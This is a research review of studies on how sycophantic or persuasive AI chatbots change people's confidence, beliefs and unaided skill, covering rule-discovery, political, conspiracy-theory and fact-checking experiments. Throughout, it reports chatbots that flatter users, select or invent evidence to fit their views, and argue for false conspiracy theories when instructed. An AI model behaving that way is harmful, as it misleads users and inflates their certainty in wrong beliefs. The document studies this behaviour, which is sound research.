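A judge-advisor experiment measures how people use the advice they are given on a set of questions. If it also records their confidence, it can show how well calibrated they are on those questions, but not whether their calibration on other questions has changed.

Jones and colleagues nearly had a way to test this. In their first three experiments, each participant answered 30 questions, discussed five of them with an adviser, and never returned to the other 25. If the researchers had asked those 25 again at the end, without the adviser, they could have seen whether people had become more or less confident in general, and whether their accuracy had changed to match. A group that answered all the questions twice without ever meeting an adviser would have shown how much of any change was due to drift or practice.

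## Agreeable chatbots and certainty about wrong ideas

Jones and colleagues told their AI which answer to argue for, often one the participant had rejected. Ordinary chatbots, by contrast, tend to agree with the user whether or not the user is right, which is known as sycophancy. This agreement can feel like a second opinion, so it could make people surer of an idea even though the idea is no more likely to be right than before.

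### Evidence chosen to fit the user's idea

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that an agreeable chatbot can make someone more certain of a wrong idea even if they apply Bayes' rule perfectly. In its argument, a person has seen a little evidence and gives each possible explanation some probability. The person tells a chatbot one explanation, chosen at random according to those probabilities. An impartial chatbot would ignore the choice and reply with new evidence from the real world, and after enough replies the person would settle on the explanation closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot replies with the kind of evidence that would exist if the person's explanation were true, and the person treats it as independent of what they said.

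Suppose there are two explanations, A and B, and the person thinks A is 70% likely. Each piece of real evidence favours the true explanation 60% of the time. The person names A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, so the sycophantic chatbot's evidence favours A with probability

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

If it favours A, Bayes' rule raises the person's belief in A to 78%. If it favours B, their belief falls to 61%. Averaged over many such people, belief in A is

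0.54 × 0.78 + 0.46 × 0.61 ≈ 0.70

which is where it started. This is true whether A or B is right, because the evidence never depended on the truth.

But each person's belief does change. Whichever explanation they come to find more likely gets named more often, which brings more evidence for it. If the conversations go on long enough, 70% of these people will become almost certain of A and the other 30% almost certain of B.

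This makes people much worse calibrated. Suppose the person's original 70% confidence in A was justified, so that A is right in 70% of such cases. At the start, people who chose A would be perfectly calibrated. By the end, everyone is nearly certain, with 70% of people sure of A and 30% sure of the alternative, but only 58% are right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). They are overconfident by about 42 points, even though the average belief in A hasn't changed.

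### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people using a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess a rule such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, an AI based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

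The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the AI. One chose sequences that fitted the participant's stated rule, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by 2". Another chose sequences that broke it, such as 2-8-14. A third used random even numbers from a prepared list. The last two had no instructions about which sequences to choose, but one was told to validate the participant enthusiastically.

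| Version of the AI | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sequences that broke the stated rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Enthusiastic validation | 11.8% | – |
| Sequences that fitted the stated rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With the default AI, people became more confident even though 94% of them were wrong. Random sequences worked much better, probably because they ruled out more wrong ideas. For example, the sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but still fits "increases in equal steps".

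The statistical evidence is stronger for confidence than for discovery. The difference in discovery between sequences that fitted people's rules and sequences that broke them could easily be due to chance. The gap between random sequences and the default AI is too large to be easily explained by chance, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Batista and Griffiths report only changes in confidence, but these are enough to put bounds on how overconfident people were. Confidence in the random group fell by 56.8 points, so it must have started at about 57 or higher. The other groups presumably started at a similar level, since everyone saw the same first sequence. People with the default AI would then have finished at 62 or higher with 5.9% of them right, making them overconfident by at least 56 points. The random group finished at 43 or lower with 29.5% right, so it was overconfident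 by at most 14 points.

More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose sequences fitted their rule. If people left because they were stuck, the random group's results look better than they should. But even if everyone who left had failed, about 25% of the random group would still have found the rule.

The size of the effect doesn't generalise to ordinary conversations, because Wason's puzzle is famous for having an obvious guess that is wrong, and participants couldn't test a guess by proposing their own sequences. The experiment also had no group without AI. It is useful for measuring calibration mainly because the rule is known, so more confidence in a wrong rule is clearly a worse judgement.

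### The assumption behind the spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Their simulated user starts out 50% sure of a claim, such as that vaccines are safe, and states an opinion in each round. The chatbot has two new pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth 60% of the time. It gives an impartial reply by passing on one of them at random, and a sycophantic reply by reporting whatever would most strengthen the user's stated opinion, even if it has to make something up.

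The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users ever became at least 99% sure of the false view. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users did. Even when 10% of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

The user in these simulations updates as an ideal Bayesian would, but starts out falsely believing that the chatbot is always impartial. Batista and Griffiths give their user the same false belief. It matters more than whether the chatbot lies. When Chandra and colleagues restricted the chatbot to true statements, false certainty became less common but still increased with sycophancy, because the chatbot could choose which truths to mention.

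The researchers also simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was. These users were much less likely to become certain of the false view. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still became certain of it more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy became easy to detect.

These informed users remain calibrated even though they are sometimes wrong, because anyone who is justifiably 99% sure will be wrong 1% of the time. To go from 50% to 99% sure of a false view, a user needs evidence that looks 99 times as likely if the view is true as if it is false. Someone who understands how the chatbot works will meet such evidence in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. The models therefore predict serious overconfidence only if people fail to allow for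 the chatbot's agreeableness.

### Certainty about politics and personal conflicts

Some evidence suggests that people fail to allow for a chatbot's agreeableness. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants in total and covered gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

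In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another with one instructed to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment used GPT-5 and the other three topics.

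Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People who talked to agreeable chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. In the third experiment, some chatbots presented facts and others only agreed or disagreed, which separated the effects of facts from those of validation. One-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the Bayesian account, in which the harm comes from how evidence is selected.

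*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on arguments between people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had voted to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either affirmed that person's actions or sided with the voters. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version felt more "in the right" by 2.07, 1.55 and 1.03 points respectively, on a scale that ran from 1 to 7 in the paper's 2025 preprint. None of the experiments had a group that received no advice, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people less sure of themselves.

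### Certainty without an agreed answer

None of these political or moral questions has an agreed answer, so nobody can calculate the share of people who were right. Greater certainty does not necessarily mean worse calibration, because someone might have been too unsure to begin with or might have heard a good argument. The Reddit votes are the closest substitute for agreed answers, but a majority can be wrong about who was at fault in a dispute.

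Researchers can sometimes detect overconfidence without knowing the answer, if people start on opposite sides of a factual claim. Suppose 100 people think a particular law would reduce gun deaths and 100 think it wouldn't, and all of them are 70% sure. Only one side can be right, so the group is 50% accurate and overconfident by 20 points. If agreeable chatbots make everyone 80% sure, the group's overconfidence rises to 30 points. This method doesn't work for general support for gun control, because two people can agree on all the facts and still want different laws. Other researchers have instead chosen claims that can be checked, as in an experiment where chatbots were told to argue for or against a conspiracy theory.

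The self-ratings that Rathje and colleagues collected are better evidence of overconfidence than the political ratings. A brief conversation about gun control can't make people more intelligent, so a rise in their self-rated intelligence doesn't reflect a real change. The higher ratings would be more accurate only if people had underrated themselves before.

All of these ratings could also reflect demand effects, which occur when participants guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. Someone who rates the same opinion before and after a conversation can easily guess that the study is about whether the conversation changed it. The cats-and-dogs group doesn't rule this out, because its members had no reason to think their views on gun control should have changed. But the third experiment makes demand effects a less likely explanation. If people were only giving the answers they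 thought the researchers expected, validation alone should have changed their ratings about as much as facts did.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, avoided some of these problems by studying choices, most of which involved real money. Their 1,510 participants each faced 10 of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest some savings, or what someone's tax bill would be. Participants began by saying which way they were leaning. Depending on random assignment, they then decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot, which was either designed to resemble ChatGPT or a version of it instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The conversations lasted about three minutes.

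The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. Without AI, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 settings, but only 10 of these changes were at least marginally significant. The one marginally significant widening was in the setting about how much people would pay for coffee.

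The result surprised most specialists. Of 249 researchers who predicted the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

Part of the narrowing may come from noise. If a conversation only made people choose more randomly, choices between two options would move towards an even split and the gap would shrink. When Conlon and Schwardmann measured certainty instead of choices in the three settings with two options, the overall estimate fell to 0.13 standard deviations but remained clearly different from zero. Noise also can't explain why people's answers became more accurate in the settings that had a right answer.

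| Study | Is there a right answer? | Compared with | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Yes | Other versions of the AI | A rule and their confidence in it |
| Rathje and colleagues | No | Cats-and-dogs chat, other chatbots | Attitudes and certainty |
| Cheng and colleagues | No, only a vote in two experiments | Non-sycophantic AI | How far they were in the right |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | In 7 of 30 settings | No AI | Choices, mostly for money |

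These studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. The increases in certainty came from chatbots instructed to agree. In the 30 decisions, instructions to be more sycophantic raised the share of supporting considerations to 77% and almost eliminated the narrowing, which fell to a statistically insignificant 0.03 standard deviations. But even this version did not push people further apart than they were without AI.

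The rule-discovery experiment is harder to reconcile, because its default AI did no better than one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. The kind of help may explain the difference. People learn nothing new from a sequence that fits their guess, but an adviser that mostly agrees can still mention a fact or objection they had overlooked. In the 30 decisions, 38% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against the participant's leaning.

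Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people also expect chatbots to be agreeable and discount what they hear. As support, they report that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than those who used it less. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and people rated agreeable chatbots as unbiased, which is evidence against this explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann also accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity.

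The experiment doesn't quite measure calibration. People became more confident that their final choice was the best one, and in the settings with a right answer their errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. These results are in different units, so they don't show whether the extra confidence was justified. There was no sign that people became surer of the side they had first leaned towards. Participants also stated how certain they were that the best choice lay within a narrow range around their own. In the seven settings with a right answer, researchers could measure overconfidence with and without AI by comparing that certainty with how often the range contained the answer.

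### What approval ratings miss

Users' ratings barely reflect these differences. In the 30 decisions, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot only 0.07 points less useful on a scale from 1 to 5, although it removed nearly all of the narrowing.

Naveed and Fain's study of accuracy and approval shows a similar problem with relying on ratings. Under pressure from a user, their model without special instructions was right 59.6% of the time, about seven times as often as the most agreeable version. Yet participants gave the two versions similar ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust, so a developer who looked only at the ratings could not have told them apart. The raters never saw the questions that exposed the difference, so this doesn't mean that they knowingly preferred wrong answers.

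Average confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a 5-point scale, with no significant difference between the chatbot versions. Even with the accurate version, confidence fell in only 13.9% of discussions. Every participant talked to an AI, so the rise might have come simply from thinking about the topic for longer.

The studies above all used single sessions. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI. The trial mainly measured social outcomes, such as whom people would turn to for advice and how satisfied they were with their interactions with others. It did not test whether participants' beliefs were accurate.

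Participants also rated how certain they were of their views after each session. Those who used the sycophantic AI were more certain than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more than those who used the neutral one, and certainty did not build up over the three weeks. Unlike in the study by Rathje and colleagues, the sycophantic AI did not make people rate themselves further above average than the neutral one did. But the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, and participants could choose from 16 topics, so the trial did not recreate the situation that Chandra and colleagues simulated, in which a chatbot keeps returning evidence for the same belief.

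## False beliefs followed for weeks after a corrective conversation

Some researchers, unlike Ibrahim and colleagues, have tracked beliefs that can be checked against the facts. They had an AI argue against a false claim in a single conversation, then asked people about that claim up to two months later.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The design comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described a theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence that the sentence was true, from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The model then tried to change the treatment group's minds by answering their reasons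 over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes on average. A control group talked to it about something unrelated, such as their experiences with firefighters. Everyone then rated their sentence again.

In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more in the group that discussed the theory than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. People in the AI groups lost about a fifth of their initial belief. The researchers had excluded anyone who started below 50, so regression to the mean alone would likely have caused some decline, but the control groups' belief fell by only 1% to 3%.

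The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment after ten days and again after two months. At both follow-ups, average belief in the AI group was within a point of its level right after the conversation. About 16% of participants missed the first follow-up and about 32% missed the second, with almost equal losses in the two groups. Even if everyone in the AI group who was missing at two months had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been about 11 points.

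In 2026 *Science* warned readers about problems with the paper's data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and its analysis code had applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. They still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The finding therefore seems sound, though the exact figures cited earlier come from the original version.

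### The same method used to spread false beliefs

In the 2024 experiments, the AI nearly always argued for the truth, so those experiments cannot show whether people were responding to good evidence or would have followed the AI in either direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both directions in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with a belief rating between 25 and 75, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

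| Study and model | Change in belief when the AI was told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2: ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
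| 4: GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – |

In Studies 1, 2 and 4, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence. In the first two studies, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it, and participants rated the versions arguing for and against the theories about equally unbiased. Arguments against the theories produced more large changes. In Study 1, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The scale may account for some of this difference, since average belief started at 55 and someone who starts at 70 has room to fall by 40 points but not to rise by 40.

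After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information. In a second conversation, an AI then rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in Study 1 and 15.4 in Study 2, which left it 5.8 and 3.2 points lower than before the first conversation. Participants received the warning and the rebuttal together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

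Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote the theories by about 60%, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. In 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it did not try to, and belief in those conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points. When it did try, it still had 64% of ordinary GPT-4o's effect in Study 2, although only 5.9% of its supporting claims were clearly false, down from 22.8%. It could mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention, as in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. The researchers recruited participants for Studies 2 and 3 separately, and those in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had a similar instruction, usually arguing against the theory even when told to promote it.

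These results change what the 2024 experiments can show about calibration. If people move about as far towards a false claim as away from it, a more accurate belief after a conversation mostly reflects which side the AI took, so it isn't evidence that the person now judges evidence better. People also remained far from calibrated after hearing the case against their theory. In Study 1 their average belief was still about 43, though fewer than one in ten of the theories were true.

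Each of the four studies took place in one session, and every participant who heard the case for a theory received a correction before leaving. So nobody knows whether false beliefs from an AI conversation last as long as corrections do.

### Common misconceptions after ten days and two months

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs*, the control group did not read or hear anything about their theory, so the experiments cannot show whether a conversation works better than ordinary reading. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) tested this with 375 people. Participants rated 16 false statements about psychology, such as "We only use 10% of our brain's full potential", from 0 to 100. The researchers took the statement each person believed most strongly, then randomly assigned the person to discuss it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a textbook-style passage of similar length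 about it, or chat with the same model about a neutral topic.

The table gives average belief in that statement among people who completed every survey, and the share of each group that missed each follow-up.

| | AI dialogue | Textbook passage | Neutral chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 91.2 | 92.7 | 89.1 |
| Straight after | 52.3 | 62.2 | 85.4 |
| After 10 days | 50.3 | 63.7 | 77.7 |
| After 2 months | 57.1 | 66.5 | 75.4 |
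| Missed the 10-day survey | 5.6% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Missed the 2-month survey | 11.2% | 8.0% | 20.0% |

After adjusting for people's starting beliefs, Corbett and Tangen found that the AI group was 12.2 points below the textbook group at ten days (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 21.3). At two months the gap was 8.1 points and no longer statistically reliable (−1.1 to 17.3). They conclude that the AI's advantage shrank over time.

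That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The interval at two months includes 12.2, so the gap may not have shrunk. In the full sample, the gap was 9.8 points straight after the activities, not much more than at two months. Both corrections still had an effect after two months, when the AI group was 20 points below the neutral group and the textbook group was 12 points below it.

The early advantage also does not show that conversation itself helps, because the AI challenged each person's reasons directly, while the textbook passages addressed the misconceptions only indirectly. A passage that stated the myth and explained why it was wrong might have done as well as the AI.

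The neutral group's belief fell by nearly 14 points over two months without any correction. Regression to the mean probably explains part of this, since the researchers had picked the highest of each person's 16 ratings. Right after the chat, people may have remembered and repeated their first rating. Some may also have looked up the statements later. From the end of the session to two months, the gap between the AI and neutral groups shrank by about 15 points, about 10 of which came from the neutral group's decline. Without the neutral group, researchers would have credited the AI with a fall of 34 points at two months instead of about 20.

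Uneven dropout makes the two-month comparison less certain. The neutral group lost a fifth of its members. If those who left were the firmest believers, the group's average belief would be too low, and both corrections would look less effective than they were. People who dropped out had started with similar beliefs to those who stayed, which is reassuring, but their beliefs two months later are unknown.

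### Why false claims alone cannot measure calibration

When every claim in a test is false, the best answer is always 0%, so someone who has learned to reject everything gets a perfect score. In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, uncertainty and resolution are both zero, because none of the claims are true at any level of confidence. The score then equals the calibration error, which is the average of p², where p is the stated probability that a claim is true.

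Discernment, which is belief in true claims minus belief in false ones, reveals this problem. Suppose a person initially gives every true claim in a test a 70% chance of being true and every false claim a 50% chance. The table compares this starting point with three ways their beliefs might change. The balanced test has equal numbers of true and false claims.

| | At the start | Learns which claims are false | Becomes more sceptical of everything | Rejects everything |
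|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in true claims | 70% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Belief in false claims | 50% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Discernment | 20 points | 40 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| Brier score, false claims only | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Brier score, balanced test | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

If the test contained only false claims, the person who learned something and the person who became more sceptical of everything would improve equally, and rejecting every claim would score best. On the balanced test, only the person who learned something improves, and rejecting every claim scores twice as badly as answering 50% throughout.

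In the first experiment in 2024, participants rated three true conspiracy theories, including the CIA's MK Ultra programme, alongside 15 false ones. Discernment rose by 1.46 points more in the AI group than in the control group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

Another result from that experiment suggests that much of the change was general scepticism. Average belief in false theories that participants had not discussed fell by 3.05 points in the AI group and rose by 1.64 in the control group, a difference of about 4.7 points. If discernment improved by only about 1.5 points, belief in the true theories must have fallen by roughly 3 points relative to the control group. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different statistical models and the test included only three true theories. If the test had included only the 15 false theories,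 the whole 4.7 points would have looked like an improvement.

About 1% of participants in the second experiment, or only about 19 people, named a conspiracy theory they believed that was actually true. Their belief did not clearly fall when the AI argued against it, but the confidence interval was wide, from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

Discernment is closer to discrimination than to calibration. The person in the table who learned which claims are false has a discernment of 40 points but is underconfident, because every claim they rated at 70% was true. A balanced set of claims would let researchers measure both discernment and calibration. The true claims would have to sound as surprising as the false ones, or people could score well by rejecting whatever sounds strange.

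Participants would also have to treat the scale as a probability, which is doubtful. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined ratings from a public website where visitors could have the same kind of conversation. The most common pair of ratings was 100 before and after (9% of people), followed by 0 both times (6%) and 50 both times (3%). The slider started at 50, so someone who clicked through without touching it would seem to be exactly 50% sure. Visitors had chosen to take part and some were probably joking, so paid participants may answer more carefully. Still, labeling 50 as "uncertain" encourages people to choose it whenever they have doubts, even if they think a claim is much more likely true than false.

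Corbett and Tangen also asked people how confident they were that they could explain the topic they had covered. Confidence averaged 76.3 out of 100 after the AI dialogue, 63.3 after the textbook passage, and 80.2 in the neutral group, whose topics included whether cats or dogs make better pets. The study didn't test these explanations, so the ratings don't show whether the AI made people overconfident about what they had learned.

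### Remembering a correction and judging a new claim

Both follow-up studies asked people about the same statements they had rated before. A person can do well on such a test by remembering that the AI called a statement a myth. Correcting the false belief is valuable, but remembering the correction doesn't require better judgement. For example, someone who has learned that we use more than 10% of our brains is no better at judging whether body language reveals lying.

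Corbett and Tangen found no sign of wider improvement. Average belief in the 15 statements each person had not discussed fell from 44.8 to 40.5 over two months in the AI group and from 43.7 to 42.7 in the neutral group, and the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. They suggest that corrections spread further among conspiracy theories because those beliefs support one another, whereas myths about psychology are mostly isolated errors. General scepticism could also explain the spread, since doubt about one secret plot could make all others, including real ones, seem less likely.

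To separate memory from judgement, researchers could ask people at each follow-up to judge two sets of claims without the AI's help. One set would contain claims they had discussed with the AI and the other would contain new claims, as in a four-week experiment on fact-checking. Both sets would need true and false claims. If people improved only on the discussed claims, they would have remembered their corrections without becoming better calibrated about other claims.

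## Four weeks of AI-assisted fact-checking, tested without the AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested people on claims they had never discussed with a chatbot. The 67 participants judged news items in three sessions over four weeks, both with the chatbot and alone. They were much more accurate with its help, but by the last session they had become worse at judging new items without it. Every participant used the chatbot, so it is hard to tell whether it caused the decline.

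### How the sessions worked

Participants judged whether news items, each a headline paired with an image, were real or fake. The researchers took 55 items at random from a collection of real news and AI-generated imitations, then removed six that their chatbot, which used GPT-4o and web search, had misjudged. The chatbot was probably right about nearly all of the remaining 49, so participants had little chance to learn when to doubt it.

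The sessions took place in weeks 0, 2 and 4 and lasted about 40 minutes each. Participants first judged four randomly selected items alone, two real and two fake. They then discussed the same items with the chatbot, which argued against wrong answers and supported right ones, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged four new items alone. In weeks 2 and 4, this last stage also included two items from the previous session, but the researchers left these out of their analysis.

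The conversations raised accuracy by 22.4 percentage points in week 0, 15.3 in week 2 and 26.1 in week 4, or 21.3 on average. People changed their answer in 81% of conversations when they had started out wrong, and kept it in 99% when they had started out right. These figures imply that average accuracy rose from roughly 73% before the conversations to roughly 94% afterwards.

### How unaided accuracy changed

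To measure how unaided accuracy changed, Rani and colleagues used a model of the form

y = a + bt + error

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t is 0, 1 or 2 for the three sessions. Each participant has their own value of a, so the model compares people with themselves. The number b is the average change in accuracy from one session to the next.

On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy fell by 7.7 points per session and was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. On the items at the start of each session, before any help, accuracy was 3.4 points higher in week 2 and 6.8 points lower in week 4, both compared with week 0. Neither start-of-session change was statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the week 4 change ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

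The evidence that people got worse only after using the AI is weak. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, but a rough calculation from the published statistics puts the margin of error on that difference at about 12 points. There is better evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that the conversations built no lasting skill. If the items were equally hard each week, the confidence interval includes at most a very small improvement.

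Nearly all of the decline at the end of the sessions came from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points per session. Accuracy on real items barely changed, so by week 4 people were calling items real about 11 points more often than in week 0. A general shift toward answering "real" does not fully explain this, because it would also have raised accuracy on real items.

### Other explanations for the decline

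Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, argues that researchers cannot safely attribute the decline to the AI without a comparison group that did the same sessions and never used it. Rani and colleagues also acknowledge this limitation. Trattner has a similar concern about a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period.

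Fatigue is one possible explanation. Participants always judged the new items last, after discussing four others with the chatbot for up to nine exchanges each. Being equally tired in every session would not make accuracy fall from week to week, but people who had lost interest by the third session might have rushed the last few items. Trattner describes a similar problem in his own study, in which two groups judged four health claims with an AI's help and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the other. He does not attribute the whole drop to losing the AI, because the unaided claims always came last.

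People may also find it harder to work alone just after having help. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that after about ten minutes of AI assistance, people did worse alone and gave up more often. They suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. As with fatigue, this effect would have to grow over the four weeks to explain the decline. Participants may have become more passive, since their rate of expressing agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. But the researchers counted words such as "yes" and "ok" as agreement, and a bored participant might type those too.

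The results from the start of each session count mainly against a third explanation, a lasting loss of skill. If people had become permanently worse at spotting fakes, they should also have done worse in later sessions before using the chatbot. The decline at that stage was smaller, which fits fatigue and the contrast with recent help better, because participants were fresh and had not just had help. However, these results don't rule out a lasting loss, because the confidence interval for this smaller decline includes one as large as the decline at the end of the sessions.

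Harder items could also have lowered accuracy. If the researchers drew every session's items from the same pool, differences in difficulty should roughly even out. But they describe the 49 items as "distributed across three study phases", which could mean that each session had its own pool. A few unusually convincing fakes in the last session could then account for much of the decline. The model doesn't adjust for item difficulty. The results from the start of the sessions count against this explanation only if both unaided stages drew on the same items.

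Drop-out is a less likely cause of the fall in accuracy. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 left before the end and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. But the analysis follows the same 67 people through all three sessions, so accuracy cannot have fallen because better participants left. Those 67 may still differ from the people who dropped out, for example in how they respond to a chatbot.

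A comparison group would get just as tired and see the same items, so researchers could subtract those effects. But they still couldn't tell a lasting loss of skill from a brief reluctance to work alone, because the AI could cause either. For that, they would also have to test people on a day when those people had not just used the AI, as Trattner proposes.

### What comparison groups change

Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning with AI Assistance* that a decline can be misleading without a comparison group. Their 189 participants played a 16-minute game in which they steered a square to catch moving circles worth different amounts. The researchers assigned each participant to receive an AI's suggestions about where to go during the first half, the second half, both halves or neither.

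Players who had the AI only in the first half scored worse in the second, but still about as well as players who had never had it. The drop therefore came from losing the AI's useful suggestions, and the experiment detected no loss of skill. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Karny and colleagues also suggest that a game based on quick perception may involve less thinking that people could hand over to an AI than a more strategic task would.

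The opposite mistake is possible when people are still learning a task. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles to solve alone, then with or without optional AI hints, then alone again. The hints were always right, but each one reduced the participant's bonus, by a small amount in one group and a larger amount in another. All three groups improved between the two unaided tests. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive hints and 1.32 in the group with cheap hints.

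A study of the cheap-hint group alone would have found only an improvement. The group may have learned less than people who had no AI, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. Final accuracy was about the same in all three groups. The cheap-hint group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without AI.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) provides the clearest evidence of harm. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes, another used a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used a tutor version that gave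 hints instead of answers.

Students using the ordinary version earned practice grades 48% higher than the textbook group's, and those using the tutor earned grades 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the textbook group. All three groups took the exam at the end of the session, so tiredness or hard questions alone cannot easily explain the difference.

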